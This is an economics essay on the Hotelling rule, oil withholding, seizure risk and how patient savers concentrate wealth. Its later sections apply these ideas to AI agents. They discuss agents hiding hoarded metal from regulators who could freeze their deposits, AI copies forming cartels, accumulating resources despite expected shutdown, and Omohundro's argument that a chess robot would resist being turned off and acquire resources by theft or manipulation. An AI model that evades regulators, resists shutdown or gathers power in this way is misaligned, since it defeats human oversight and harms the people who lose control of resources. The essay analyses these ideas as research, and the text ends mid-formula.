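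Miller and Upton used the share prices of American oil and gas companies to estimate what investors were paying for reserves. When the price of a barrel net of extraction cost rose by 1 dollar, the value of a barrel in the ground rose by about 90 cents, which was statistically indistinguishable from the dollar that the valuation principle predicts. Economists often cite this as the rule's most successful test. But as Livernois recounts, when Miller and Upton repeated the test with newer data, they got only about 50 cents. Adelman (1993) found a similar figure in actual sales of reserves and declared both the rule and the valuation principle "thoroughly discredited". Cairns and Davis (1998) got about 70 cents for gold.

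Davis and Cairns (1999) responded that an oil company can't sell a field's oil whenever it likes. Reservoir pressure limits how much oil comes up each year, and regulations may limit it further. With these constraints and prices that rise more slowly than the discount rate, their model gave a value of around 50 cents under reasonable assumptions.

The lower values can be consistent with a normal return. Suppose the price net of costs stays at 40 and the interest rate is 5%. A barrel that will not reach the surface for about 14 years is then worth 20 today. A buyer at that price earns 5% a year until the barrel can be sold. Leaving it in the ground after that earns nothing more, so in this example a patient agent could profit from owning oil reserves but not from withholding the oil.

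Berck and Bentley (1997) also used the valuation principle to study a real case of withholding. In 1968 and 1978 the American government put a considerable amount of old-growth timber into Redwood National Park in California, which took it off the market for good. Berck and Bentley estimated how much this raised the value of the timber that remained in private hands. Using a model of the timber market, they did not reject the restrictions that the Hotelling rule implies. The government withheld the trees to conserve them, and other owners received the gain.

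### Producers with large stocks in a laboratory

An experiment can remove the discoveries, technical changes and unknown costs that complicate real markets. In *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule* (2011), van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans paired people as the only two producers of a resource and gave each a limited stock to sell over time, large for some producers and small for others.

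Producers with small stocks roughly followed the best plan. Those with large stocks persistently sold more than they should have, so their prices were too low. They paid less attention to how today's sales would affect what they could sell later, and they seem to have paid more attention to their rival. Van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans suggest that real producers may behave similarly, since most have enough reserves for decades and planning that far ahead takes a lot of effort for little gain.

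An AI agent that can plan far ahead with little effort might avoid this mistake and sell more slowly than a human owner, even if both discounted the future at the same rate. This is a guess based on an experiment on people, and it concerns foresight more than patience. The effect would also be limited, because a better planner would still sell when its rent was growing too slowly.

### How discoveries can hide the rule

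Unexpected discoveries lower the price of a mineral by making it less scarce, and some have been very large. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated that there was at most a 5% chance that at least 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be found and developed. Livernois calculates that the world produced 478 billion barrels over about the next two decades, and it still had proven reserves of over 1,000 billion at the end.

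Livernois simulated a market that follows the Hotelling rule but has falling extraction costs, four surprise discoveries and random noise. An economist who saw only the first 50 or 60 of the 100 periods would find hardly any sign of the rule. The price starts rising only later, as discoveries stop and the rising rent outweighs the savings from better technology.

Ekeland and colleagues prove a related result for their model of random discoveries, in which the price rises at the interest rate on average. This average includes cases in which explorers have searched everywhere and the price has jumped. Before that jump, while people are still exploring for the mineral, the expected price rises more slowly than the interest rate.

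This effect can be large. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and each year there is a 4% chance that exploration ends and the price doubles. Owners then earn about 5% a year on average if the price rises by only 1% in the other years. Anyone who looked only at the record before the jump would think the mineral was a poor investment, although its expected return was fair for the risk.

This defence becomes harder to believe as the record gets longer. With a 4% chance each year, the probability of going 120 years without a jump is under 1%. A 1% chance each year raises that probability to about 30%, but then the price would have to increase sixfold to make up for 120 flat years. Many minerals would also have to go without a jump over the same period. Random discoveries probably explain some of the missing price growth, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

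Technology is also an incomplete explanation. To make mineral prices fall relative to other prices, it would usually have to improve faster in mining than elsewhere and also make up for worsening ore. In Canadian asbestos mining, better technology alone would have raised productivity by 76% between 1953 and 1982, about as much as in textiles, but worsening ore limited the actual gain to 13%. Livernois thinks discoveries and expectations about future technology must also have kept prices down. Market power can also hide the rule, since a monopolist starts with a higher price and raises it more slowly.

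A rejection of the rule may come from a bad estimate of costs, while a favourable result, such as the one for timber, may come from data too noisy to reject it. Livernois still defends the rule because it follows from assuming that firms think ahead and maximize the value of what they own, but he also cites Cairns's view that mining firms make no effort to include scarcity rent in their decisions. Firms don't need to know the term to act on the incentive, but someone in the market has to compare the return on ore with the return on other assets.

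### What Hotelling designed the rule for

Some historians think these tests applied Hotelling's rule to things it was not meant to describe. *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics of natural resources* (2020), an article by CNRS, the French national research organization, describes archival work by the historians Roberto Ferreira da Cunha and Antoine Missemer, who conclude that Hotelling meant the rule for abstract assets, not for actual minerals or energy. Between 1925 and 1930, Hotelling identified geological constraints that changed his result, such as costs that rise as extraction proceeds and the expense of increasing output quickly. With these included, production could follow a bell-shaped path. The economist Robert Solow named the simple equation the "Hotelling rule" only after the oil crisis of 1973.

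This helps explain why the simple rule fits mines badly, but the rule could still fit assets its inventor did not have in mind. The asset in the theory has a known size, and its owner can sell any amount at any time. Old-growth timber comes fairly close. An oil field doesn't, because its size is uncertain and its pressure limits how fast the owner can extract and sell the oil.

### What a patient holder would have earned

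The owner of refined metal in a warehouse gains only if the price rises. If the price just keeps up with inflation, even an agent that discounts at 1% and has no other investment should sell now. The price studies suggest that most mineral prices have roughly kept up with inflation over most long periods.

The return on ore in the ground is less certain. It depends on scarcity rent, which may have grown while prices stayed flat, but direct tests of this have produced conflicting results. A mine or an oil field can be a good investment if its price is low enough. But much of the return then comes from extracting the mineral on schedule, so a patient owner would still supply the market.

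Waiting would have been very profitable in some periods. The price of copper quadrupled between 2001 and 2007, rising 26% a year. But an agent that had already held copper through 30 years of flat prices would have earned only about 3.9% a year over the whole 36 years. Anyone who bought just before the boom, whether patient or not, would have made most of the profit.

An agent might expect the future to be different, for instance because it foresees AI systems building a great deal. This would be a reason to buy minerals only if other buyers had not already bid up the price for the same reason. The agent would need to know something that other buyers don't, and then even an impatient agent could profit by buying early and selling once the news came out.

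The record therefore weakens the case for hoarding minerals as an investment. It is less relevant to an agent that wants them for some other purpose, such as securing its own supply or keeping them from a rival. If the price is flat and loans pay 5% after inflation, holding metal worth 1 million costs about 50,000 a year in lost interest, plus storage, which a rich agent could afford for a long time.

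## Oil producers facing seizure, sunk costs and market power

The basic rule assumes that mine owners have secure title, can extract any amount at any date and are too small to affect the price. All three assumptions often fail for oil producers. A government may seize the field, a well costs a lot before any oil flows, and a few countries own enough oil to influence the world price. Under these conditions, patience can lead an owner to pump faster, and even an impatient owner can have good reasons to hold oil back.

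### The return that makes up for a risk of seizure

Suppose oil in the ground faces a 10% chance of seizure each year and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who sells a barrel for 100 and lends the money safely has 105 after a year. An owner who keeps the barrel has only a 90% chance of still owning it, so the barrel must then be worth about 117 for keeping it to pay as much on average as selling. The price therefore has to rise by almost 17% a year. Adding the two rates gives 15%, which is exact if interest and risk both build up continuously.

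Even a small risk of seizure leads owners to sell earlier. In the earlier example with 100 units of ore and two sale dates 30 years apart, competing owners who face no such risk sell about 81 units at the first date. If every owner faces a 2% yearly risk of seizure, and whoever seizes the ore sells it at the second date, owners sell about 89 units at the first date. If the yearly risk is 10%, they sell 99.

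Even a patient owner who fears seizure has reason to sell the oil sooner, as long as the proceeds are safe. But if the government could take the bank deposit as easily as the oil field, selling would offer no protection. The owner would have a reason to spend sooner, but no reason to hold money instead of oil.

Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, wrote that if the oil companies of the time had seen a significant chance of nationalization, they would have extracted too fast. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* traces this view to Long (1975) and calls it the conventional wisdom since then, but describes the evidence as mixed.

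### How a lower discount rate can speed up drilling

One reason for the mixed evidence is that wells cost money to drill. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, argued that a lower discount rate does not always conserve a resource, although most economists assumed it did.

Suppose a well costs 1,000 to drill and then brings in 110 a year, after running costs, for 15 years. At a discount rate of 10% this income is worth about 837 today, so the owner leaves the oil in the ground. At 5% it is worth about 1,142, and at 1% about 1,525. If the owner expects no change in prices or costs, waiting only postpones the gain, so an owner who discounts at 5% or less should drill now.

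Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, explains that a higher discount rate encourages extraction by lowering the value of keeping the resource, but discourages it by raising the cost of the capital needed for extraction. Farzin showed that the balance also depends on the size of the stock and on how much capital a substitute for the resource requires. Buyers switch to the substitute once oil becomes too expensive, so if a lower discount rate makes the substitute cheaper to build, the price of oil cannot rise as far and owners gain less by waiting. Farzin found that there are always at least two ranges of stock size in which a lower discount rate speeds up depletion.

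These results concern the interest rate at which the producer can raise money. As with the mine, the owner's personal patience matters only if the owner cannot borrow or lend freely.

A risk of seizure can therefore slow extraction too. At a 5% interest rate and a 10% yearly chance of seizure, a new well's income is worth only about 595, far less than the cost of drilling it. The owner has reason to pump existing wells as fast as possible and to avoid drilling new ones.

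### Ownership risk and oil output across countries

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, measured which effect is larger. In their model, a yearly chance of expropriation works like a higher discount rate. Expropriation includes theft, unexpected taxes and unreliable courts as well as outright seizure. The *American Economic Review* published a later version of the paper as Deacon and Bohn (2000).

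Bohn and Deacon couldn't observe this risk directly, so they estimated it from politics. Using 3,225 yearly observations of countries, they related total investment to the type of government and to events such as revolutions, political assassinations and changes of constitution, while allowing for income, schooling and trade. Investment as a share of national output was 8.5 percentage points higher in parliamentary democracies than in otherwise similar monarchies. They combined the political effects into an index of ownership security and tested whether it also predicted the use of oil and forests.

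A country whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between countries, drilled about 46% more wells and produced about 25% more oil each year relative to its known reserves. Greater security had the opposite effect on forests, which people can clear with little equipment. The same difference in the index went with a five-year change in forest cover that was 2.3 percentage points more favourable, about half the average change in the sample.

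If a risk of seizure works like impatience, these results suggest that patience favours keeping trees and pumping oil. But the evidence comes almost entirely from differences between countries. When Bohn and Deacon gave each country its own baseline, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or oil output. Market power may also explain part of the result. OPEC members tend to produce slowly relative to their reserves, and several are monarchies, which score low on the index. Controlling for OPEC membership in every year, instead of only from 1974 to 1985, cut the estimated effect on output by nearly half.

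Bohn and Deacon also looked at changes over time within each of 25 countries. The index had a significant effect in only seven. West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey produced oil faster when ownership was more secure. Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was unusually insecure and conditions changed a lot, produced it faster when the risk was higher. This fits the theory that a new threat makes owners pump more from the wells they have, while a lasting threat keeps them from investing.

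The kind of threat may also matter. Assassinations and guerrilla warfare were associated with faster production, though usually with lower investment. Bohn and Deacon suggest that such events signal a danger to the oil reserves, while an unfavourable type of government signals a danger to the equipment. They admit that other explanations are possible.

### Which decisions respond to the oil price in Texas

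Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, examined whether owners hold back oil from existing wells when waiting is more profitable. In Texas data from 1990 to 2007, output from existing wells fell by roughly 10% a year and did not respond to oil prices. The number of new wells and the cost of renting a drilling rig both followed the oil price closely.

The explanation is underground pressure. In *Hotelling Under Pressure* (2018), an article from the University of Maryland's Department of Agricultural and Resource Economics (AREC), Salant compares an oil field to shaken soda cans. The owner chooses how many to open. Once a can is open, the soda comes out quickly at first and then more slowly. The owner can hold a thumb over the hole to save soda, but cannot later get all of it out at once.

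Suppose a well produces a tenth of its remaining oil each year. An owner who shuts it for a year and gives up 100 barrels gets back only 10 extra barrels the next year, 9 the year after, and so on. Suppose also that oil sells for 100 a barrel today and will sell for 120 from next year on. If the owner could sell all 100 barrels next year, each would be worth 114 today at an interest rate of 5%, and waiting would be profitable. But because the barrels come back over many years, they are worth an average of only 80 each today, so the owner should keep pumping.

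Oil owners had to choose between pumping and waiting in 1998 and 1999. According to Pathe (2014), in *Think you know how oil prices work?*, oil was very cheap and futures markets implied that its price would rise faster than the interest rate. Anderson and colleagues' model explains why pumping at full capacity could still be the best choice.

A very patient owner who cannot lend might decide differently. At a discount rate of 1%, each deferred barrel in the example is worth about 109, so the owner should shut the well.

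Small producers therefore withhold oil mostly by delaying drilling. In Anderson and colleagues' version of the Hotelling rule, the owner compares the profit from drilling a well now with the profit from drilling it later. Withholding oil this way is hard to recognize because undrilled land may contain oil that the owner is saving, oil that is too expensive to extract, or no oil at all.

Newell and Prest (2017), in *Is the US the New Swing Producer?*, found the same pattern in about 164,000 wells across five American states. They studied drilling, well preparation and pumping separately, and concluded that producers responded to prices through drilling. A 1% rise in the oil price led producers to drill about 1.1% more conventional wells and 1.3% more wells for tight oil, which they release by fracturing the rock. Anderson and colleagues had earlier estimated an increase of 0.6% for Texas.

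A tight oil well loses almost 80% of its initial output within a year, so an owner who stops drilling will soon have much less to sell. Raising output again takes longer. Newell and Prest estimate that a 50% rise in the oil price would bring 1 to 2 million extra barrels a day from the United States, but only over one to two years. Saudi Arabia and a few other OPEC countries can respond faster because they keep some production capacity idle. They withhold oil that their wells could produce, and their size gives them a reason to do so that Texas owners lack.

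### Why a cartel sells less at first

A small owner can sell another barrel without affecting the price. A cartel that does the same lowers the price of every other barrel it sells that year, so it considers marginal revenue, the amount an extra sale changes its total income. It may therefore withhold a barrel even when the price is more than high enough for a competitor to sell.

In the two-date example, a single owner of all 100 units would sell 50 at each date, at a price of 50 each time. By selling fewer units at the first date than competing owners would, the single owner raises the present value of total income by more than 60%.

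This owner's patience doesn't affect the schedule, because revenue at each date is highest when the owner sells 50 units. An owner who discounts at 10% therefore chooses the same schedule as one who discounts at 1%. With a smaller stock, the discount rate would also matter, but the owner would still have a separate reason to hold units back.

Market power leads to withholding only in some cases. An ordinary monopolist can produce less, but the owner of an exhaustible stock usually wants to sell all of it eventually. As Stiglitz points out, such an owner can gain only by moving sales from one date to another. If extraction costs nothing and buyers respond equally strongly to price changes at every date, a monopolist sells on the same schedule as competitors would. It sells less at first if buyers will be more sensitive to price later, for example because they will have better substitutes.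 Extraction costs can also lead it to sell less at first.

In the two-date example, buyers are more sensitive to price at the second date. On the competitive schedule, a 1% price rise would reduce purchases by about 0.2% at the first date and about 4% at the second. The single owner therefore gains by moving sales to the second date, when extra units lower the price by a smaller percentage.

Most cartels also face producers outside the agreement. *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure* (Salant, 1976) models the oil market as one cartel with large reserves and many small competitors. The cartel restricts its sales, and the competitors sell as much as they like at the higher price. Eventually the competitors run out, leaving the cartel as the only supplier. Salant also showed that a disproportionate share of the extra profit goes to the competitors.

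The example gives similar results if a cartel owns 60 units and competitors own the other 40. The competitors sell all of theirs at the first date, while the cartel sells about 26 units and keeps 34 for the second date. The table compares this with the other cases, all at an interest rate of 5%.

| Owners of the 100 units | Units that sell first | First price | Price 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
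| Competing owners | 81 | 19 | 81 |
| Competing owners with a 2% yearly risk of seizure | 89 | 11 | 89 |
| Cartel with 60 units, competitors with 40 | 66 | 34 | 66 |
| One owner | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The competitors own 40% of the ore but receive more than two thirds of the extra profit. Each cartel member would therefore like the others to restrict sales while it sells freely, which makes such agreements hard to maintain.

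A cartel that cannot lend withholds more if it is patient. With a discount rate of 1%, it sells about 21 units first instead of 26. But most of the restriction would remain if it were no more patient than anyone else. Traders who try to corner a market in a metal also withhold supply to raise the price, and they may want to sell within months.

### OPEC+ targets in late 2026

OPEC and its allies, known together as OPEC+, still set production targets. Seven member countries, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, agreed on 1 November 2026 to leave their targets unchanged for December, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026). They met again on 29 November. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for 2027 and had last agreed to raise output in August.

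The producers say they aim to keep the market stable, and they did not explain the targets as a way to save oil for later generations. Iraq was negotiating for a higher limit, as we would expect if it wanted to sell more at the price the group's restraint supports, though it could also simply need the money.

Current output is a poor guide to how much these countries are choosing to withhold. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most Gulf members were pumping well below their targets because of the conflict between Iran and the United States. The targets were therefore not limiting their output. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was about $91 a barrel in late November and had moved between $72 and $114 since the war began in February. Someone who saw only the low output and high prices could easily mistake the effects of a blocked shipping route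 for hoarding.

### An AI agent that may be shut down

None of this research covers software, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. A risk of shutdown or of losing its holdings makes an agent act less patiently, sometimes much less. If an agent discounts at 1% a year, has a 10% chance of shutdown each year and would get nothing from its holdings afterwards, it should value 100 in 30 years at about 3 today, compared with 74 if there were no risk of shutdown.

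The agent's response also depends on which assets are at risk. It should sell its metal if regulators could seize the metal but not its bank deposits. But if they could easily freeze its deposits and would struggle to find the warehouse where it kept the metal, it might hoard metal even if it were quite impatient. A shutdown that made everything worthless to the agent would favour neither metal nor deposits, but it would give the agent a reason to use both sooner.

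As with oil wells, the risk could also discourage the agent from building things. If it expected to lose a factory within a few years, it might never build it, and might leave the materials and land unused. More secure ownership could then lead the agent to use more resources, although it would also make storing metal more attractive.

Market power could give even a short-sighted agent a reason to withhold supply. A large group of agents might also maintain a cartel more easily than oil exporters do. If the agents shared one goal and did not care which of them earned the profit, none would gain by selling more at the others' expense. This seems plausible for copies of one system working for the same owner, but not for copies working for rival companies.

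The risk of shutdown matters much less if someone who shares the agent's goals inherits its resources. An agent that cares about medical research, for instance, may be content for a hospital or a later AI system to take over its stock. If the heir would use the stock just as well, the agent should again value 100 in 30 years at 74, despite the 10% yearly risk. If the heir would achieve only half as much, the value is still about 39. Such an agent could keep accumulating for its heir even if it expected to be shut down within a few years.

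## An economy in which one saver is more patient than the rest

A patient mine owner who can lend has no special reason to hold ore, because the market interest rate determines when the ore sells. This argument takes the interest rate as given, which is reasonable for one small owner. But a saver who accumulates for centuries may eventually own enough to change the rate.

### Ramsey's two classes

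Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, compared the rate at which a family discounts future enjoyment with the interest rate. If the discount rate is below the interest rate, the family gains by postponing some of its spending, so it saves and can spend more every year. If the discount rate is higher, the family spends early, uses up its capital and borrows as long as anyone will lend to it.

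At the end of the article, Ramsey imagined a country of families that live forever and differ in patience. He conjectured that it would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the point at which more income adds no enjoyment.

Ramsey also considered people who do not care about their heirs. They save when young and spend everything before they die, so patient people own more on average but never end up owning all the wealth. The conjecture therefore depends on wealth staying with the same patient owner for a very long time, which seems easier for software or a foundation than for a person.

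### From 1% of the wealth to half of it

Suppose every investment pays 5% a year and everyone lives on investment income. Savers value spending by its logarithm, so each saver's best plan is again to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, here equal to their discount rate. A patient saver who discounts at 1% spends 1% of their wealth a year, and their wealth grows 4% a year. Everyone else discounts at 4%, so their wealth grows 1% a year.

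If the patient saver starts with 1% of all wealth, the others together own 99 times as much. The patient saver's wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than theirs, so with continuous compounding it catches up after ln(99) / 0.03 years, or about 153 years.

| Years | Patient saver's share of wealth | Patient saver's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 17% | 5% |
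| 153 | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | 80% | 50% |

After 153 years, the other savers own more than four times what they started with, and they still do most of the spending.

The 153 years depend on the gap between the discount rates, not on the return. If investments paid 10%, the patient saver's wealth would grow 9% a year and the others' 6%, and the patient saver would still own half of all wealth after 153 years. If the others discounted at 2% instead of 4%, reaching half would take about 460 years. If the patient saver had a 3% yearly risk of shutdown and no heir, it would act as if it discounted at 4%, and would have no advantage over others who discount at that rate.

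### How the interest rate falls

A return of 5% may not last. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls as savers accumulate capital. At a return of 4%, the impatient savers' wealth stops growing. At 3%, it shrinks by 1% a year while the patient saver's still grows by 2%. The patient saver's share of total wealth rises as fast as before, because the lower return reduces everyone's growth rate by the same amount.

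The patient saver stops accumulating only when the return falls to 1%, the saver's own discount rate. In an economy that does not grow, the interest rate therefore settles at the discount rate of the most patient saver.

Becker (1980) proved Ramsey's conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Households in Becker's model earn wages but cannot borrow against them, as Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. In the model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others spend exactly what they earn.

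Impatient households can lose all their capital and still end up with almost the same income. Suppose capital receives a third of output and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. If every household discounts at 4%, the interest rate settles at 4%. If one household instead discounts at 1%, the rate eventually settles at 1%, the capital stock ends up about 84% larger, and wages are about 22% higher. The higher wages almost exactly replace the income that the impatient households used to earn from capital. The patient household owns all the capital but receives only about 8% of total income after depreciation, because the return is so low.

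### Lending compared with hoarding

The patient household in Becker's model accumulates capital but doesn't withhold it, because firms rent and use it. Hoarding would usually be a poor way to become as rich.

Suppose the patient saver in the 153-year example had bought metal whose price only kept up with inflation, and had sold 1% of it each year to live on. Its wealth would have shrunk by 1% a year while everyone else's grew. After 153 years, its share would have fallen from 1% to about 0.05%, even if storage were free.

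Ore whose scarcity rent rose at the interest rate would earn the same return as a loan. But according to Trammell, natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so a saver who came to own half of all wealth would have to hold mostly other assets.

Patience still affects the supply of ore indirectly, through the interest rate. In the two-date example with 100 units of ore, a fall in the rate from 5% to 1% reduces sales at the first date from about 81 units to about 57. This happens even if the mine owners are impatient and have no contact with the patient saver. Limiting how much ore any one agent may own would not prevent it.

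A lower interest rate can instead speed up extraction where drilling or digging is expensive, as with oil wells. A saver who starts with 1% of the wealth would take a long time to lower the rate much, unless many others were equally patient.

### When other households keep some capital

Becker's result requires secure property and households that never die or change their preferences. The ban on borrowing against wages matters too, but it protects impatient households. Mitra and Sorger describe a result by Bewley (1982) that, without this ban, all but the most patient households eventually consume nothing because they have in effect promised all their future wages to their creditors. Bankruptcy law makes such an outcome unlikely for people.

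The result also depends on how economists model time. Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, the impatient households own no capital after some finite date. If time moves in steps, as in Becker's version, this may not happen. Capital can rise and fall in cycles or even chaotically, and in one published example the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The steady state still exists in these cases, but the economy may never reach it.

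Births and deaths make ownership less concentrated. In a model from *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018), people die at random and newcomers replace them. Differences in patience then produce a Pareto tail, in which a few people have enormous fortunes but no household owns everything.

*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy whose newcomers live forever but arrive with no wealth. Depending on conditions, either the most patient agents own all the capital or others keep some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. Population growth probably helps less patient agents keep capital because the newcomers need equipment. The most patient agents must keep saving to provide it, and they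 do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. That return may be high enough for somewhat less patient agents to save as well.

### Ownership after full automation

In Becker's model, rising wages compensate people who own nothing. Trammell argues that this has also limited inequality in the past, because extra hammers are worth little without more workers to use them. Once robots can do all the work, extra robots stay useful, so the return on capital need not fall and wages need not rise. The example with a fixed 5% return, in which the patient saver's share keeps growing, would then be a better guide than Becker's model.

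Trammell thinks the eventual owners would have to stick to their plan and avoid ruin, as well as being wealthy and patient. Someone who put everything into ventures with a 5% yearly chance of total loss would have less than one chance in 2,000 of still having any money after 153 years. Trammell expects the winners to invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and so avoids any bet that could lose everything.

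Some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they have not ended up owning the world. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell explained that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel thinks longer lives, or trusts that commit to keep accumulating, could remove this obstacle. He adds that AI agents or firms that keep growing would become more common because they grow, and that only a few would need to do this to end up with most of the economy.

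Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, replied that most people eventually have enough and start spending, especially if the return on capital falls. This is a good objection to a forecast about typical people, but a weaker one to the claim that a few exceptions would be enough, which he did not dispute.

Trammell also points out that some agents save a lot because each extra robot is worth nearly as much to them as the one before. These agents may be no more patient than anyone else, which is another reason observers cannot infer an agent's discount rate from its behaviour.

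Governments could limit this accumulation without restricting the supply of any resource. Trammell suggests that a minimum spending rate for individuals could stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. American foundations already face a similar rule and generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, although he says they can largely get around it. In the 153-year example, requiring everyone to spend at least 4% of their wealth each year would remove the patient saver's whole advantage, but it would also reduce investment and leave the economy with less capital.

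### A race to own AI labour

Households may also save aggressively without being unusually patient. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that all discount the future equally and expect AI to replace human labour at some uncertain date. On that date, productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year, and the income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. In the main version of the model, a household that is 10% richer than another at that point controls 10% more AI labour.

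Each household therefore wants to be richer than the others when AI arrives. Maresca took the probable dates from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and calculated the interest rates in the first year:

| Forecast and rule for sharing AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, equal shares | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra, shares proportional to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
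| Metaculus, equal shares | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus, shares proportional to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Interest rates rise because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital wants compensation. Households at first save about 80% of output, and the return from using capital in production falls as they accumulate more. But since they all save equally, none gains a larger share, and Maresca compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

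Maresca admits that the savings rates are extreme. The model also fixes the date when AI arrives, but so much saving could pay for data centres and bring the date forward. Some of the saving would then be less wasteful than the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

In Becker's model, heavy saving by the patient household lowers the interest rate, which slows the sale of ore. But in Maresca's model, heavy saving by competing households raises the rate, which could make mines run out sooner.

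This would change if ore counted as capital in the race. Maresca's model has no ore, but if owning ore helped secure a share of AI labour, an owner would have the same reason to keep it as to keep a factory. The owner might then hold on to ore even if its price grew at a rate well below the interest rate. Unlike a factory, ore produces nothing while it is kept, so competition could lead to real hoarding in this case, including by impatient owners.

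### Does expected AI growth raise interest rates?

Expected growth could raise interest rates even without a race. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. With logarithmic utility, the interest rate is roughly the discount rate plus the growth rate of consumption. If people discount at 1%, the interest rate is about 3% when consumption grows 2% a year and about 31% when it grows 30%. So even a very patient saver could not push the rate down to 1% in a fast-growing economy.

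The same reasoning applies if people expect AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be useless. In a post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Decker (2025) objects in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth also brings better goods and new ones. If AI made it possible to buy things that no amount of money can buy today, an extra dollar could be worth more in the future than now. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall.

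Decker's point makes it harder to infer investors' beliefs about AI from interest rates, but it probably does not reverse the usual effect. People can buy far more kinds of goods than they could a century ago, but most would still get less from an extra dollar than their poorer great-grandparents did. A treatment that greatly extended life might be an exception, since people would want to save for it and for the extra years.

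Bond prices have so far moved in the direction Decker describes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases by four AI labs between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks.

In an earlier version of their study, which covered fewer releases, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which lower yields mean that investors expect less consumption growth. In the larger study, however, yields fell mainly around releases that forecasters saw as good news about the pace of AI progress, so disappointment with the new models seems an unlikely explanation. Investors may have become less certain about the future, which is also a reason to save, or they may expect money to be more useful later.

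These explanations have different implications for mine owners. If yields fall because investors want to save more, ore in the ground becomes more attractive relative to bonds, so owners should sell more slowly. If investors expect less growth, they probably also expect weaker demand for ore, which gives owners a reason to sell sooner.

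## Power-seeking theorems and the drive to acquire resources

In the economists' models, patient savers grow rich by lending and buying assets, and mine owners compare holding ore with holding other assets. People who expect AI agents to gather resources usually start from the simpler idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Some researchers have formalized this idea in theorems. Patience matters less in these theorems than one might expect, and none of them includes a market where an agent could sell a resource and buy something more useful.

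### Why almost any goal calls for resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives an early version of the argument, warning that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. A talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a chess robot. The robot would resist being turned off, because it couldn't play chess afterward. It would also try to get more computers and energy, because they would let it play more and better chess. Omohundro argues that the same is true of almost all goals, since more space, time, energy and matter would help achieve them.

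*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later article on Omohundro's website, predicts that AI systems will take other people's resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". This list includes trade but doesn't specify when an agent would prefer it to theft. The article also predicts that agents will work quickly on using resources more efficiently, because each improvement requires resources once and then brings benefits for as long as the system lasts. This gives a patient agent another reason to spend resources early instead of storing them.

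Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that even a superintelligence without rivals could always use more computing power than it needs to run its own mind, for example to build backups and defences. Even an agent that wanted to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, as long as the checks did not require giving up anything it cared about.

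Bostrom also considers whether impatience would eventually stop an agent from expanding through space. It need not, because the agent discounts the resources it will use for later probes as well as the resources those probes will gain. At any ordinary discount rate, resources that arrive in a million years have almost no present value, but neither do the resources used to launch a probe shortly before then.

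This argument is correct, but patience still affects whether expansion is worthwhile at all. Suppose a probe takes 100 years to start returning anything. An agent that discounts at 1% a year should launch it if it will return more than 2.7 times the resources put into it. At 5%, the probe would have to return more than about 130 times those resources. These thresholds are the same whether the probe is launched today or in a million years. A very impatient superintelligence might never develop the probes, and Bostrom mentions a high discount rate as one reason not to develop a technology.

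Bostrom adds that collecting resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, and that competition from equally powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent decides which of its resources to use in each region, and these resources determine what it can do there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is

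U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

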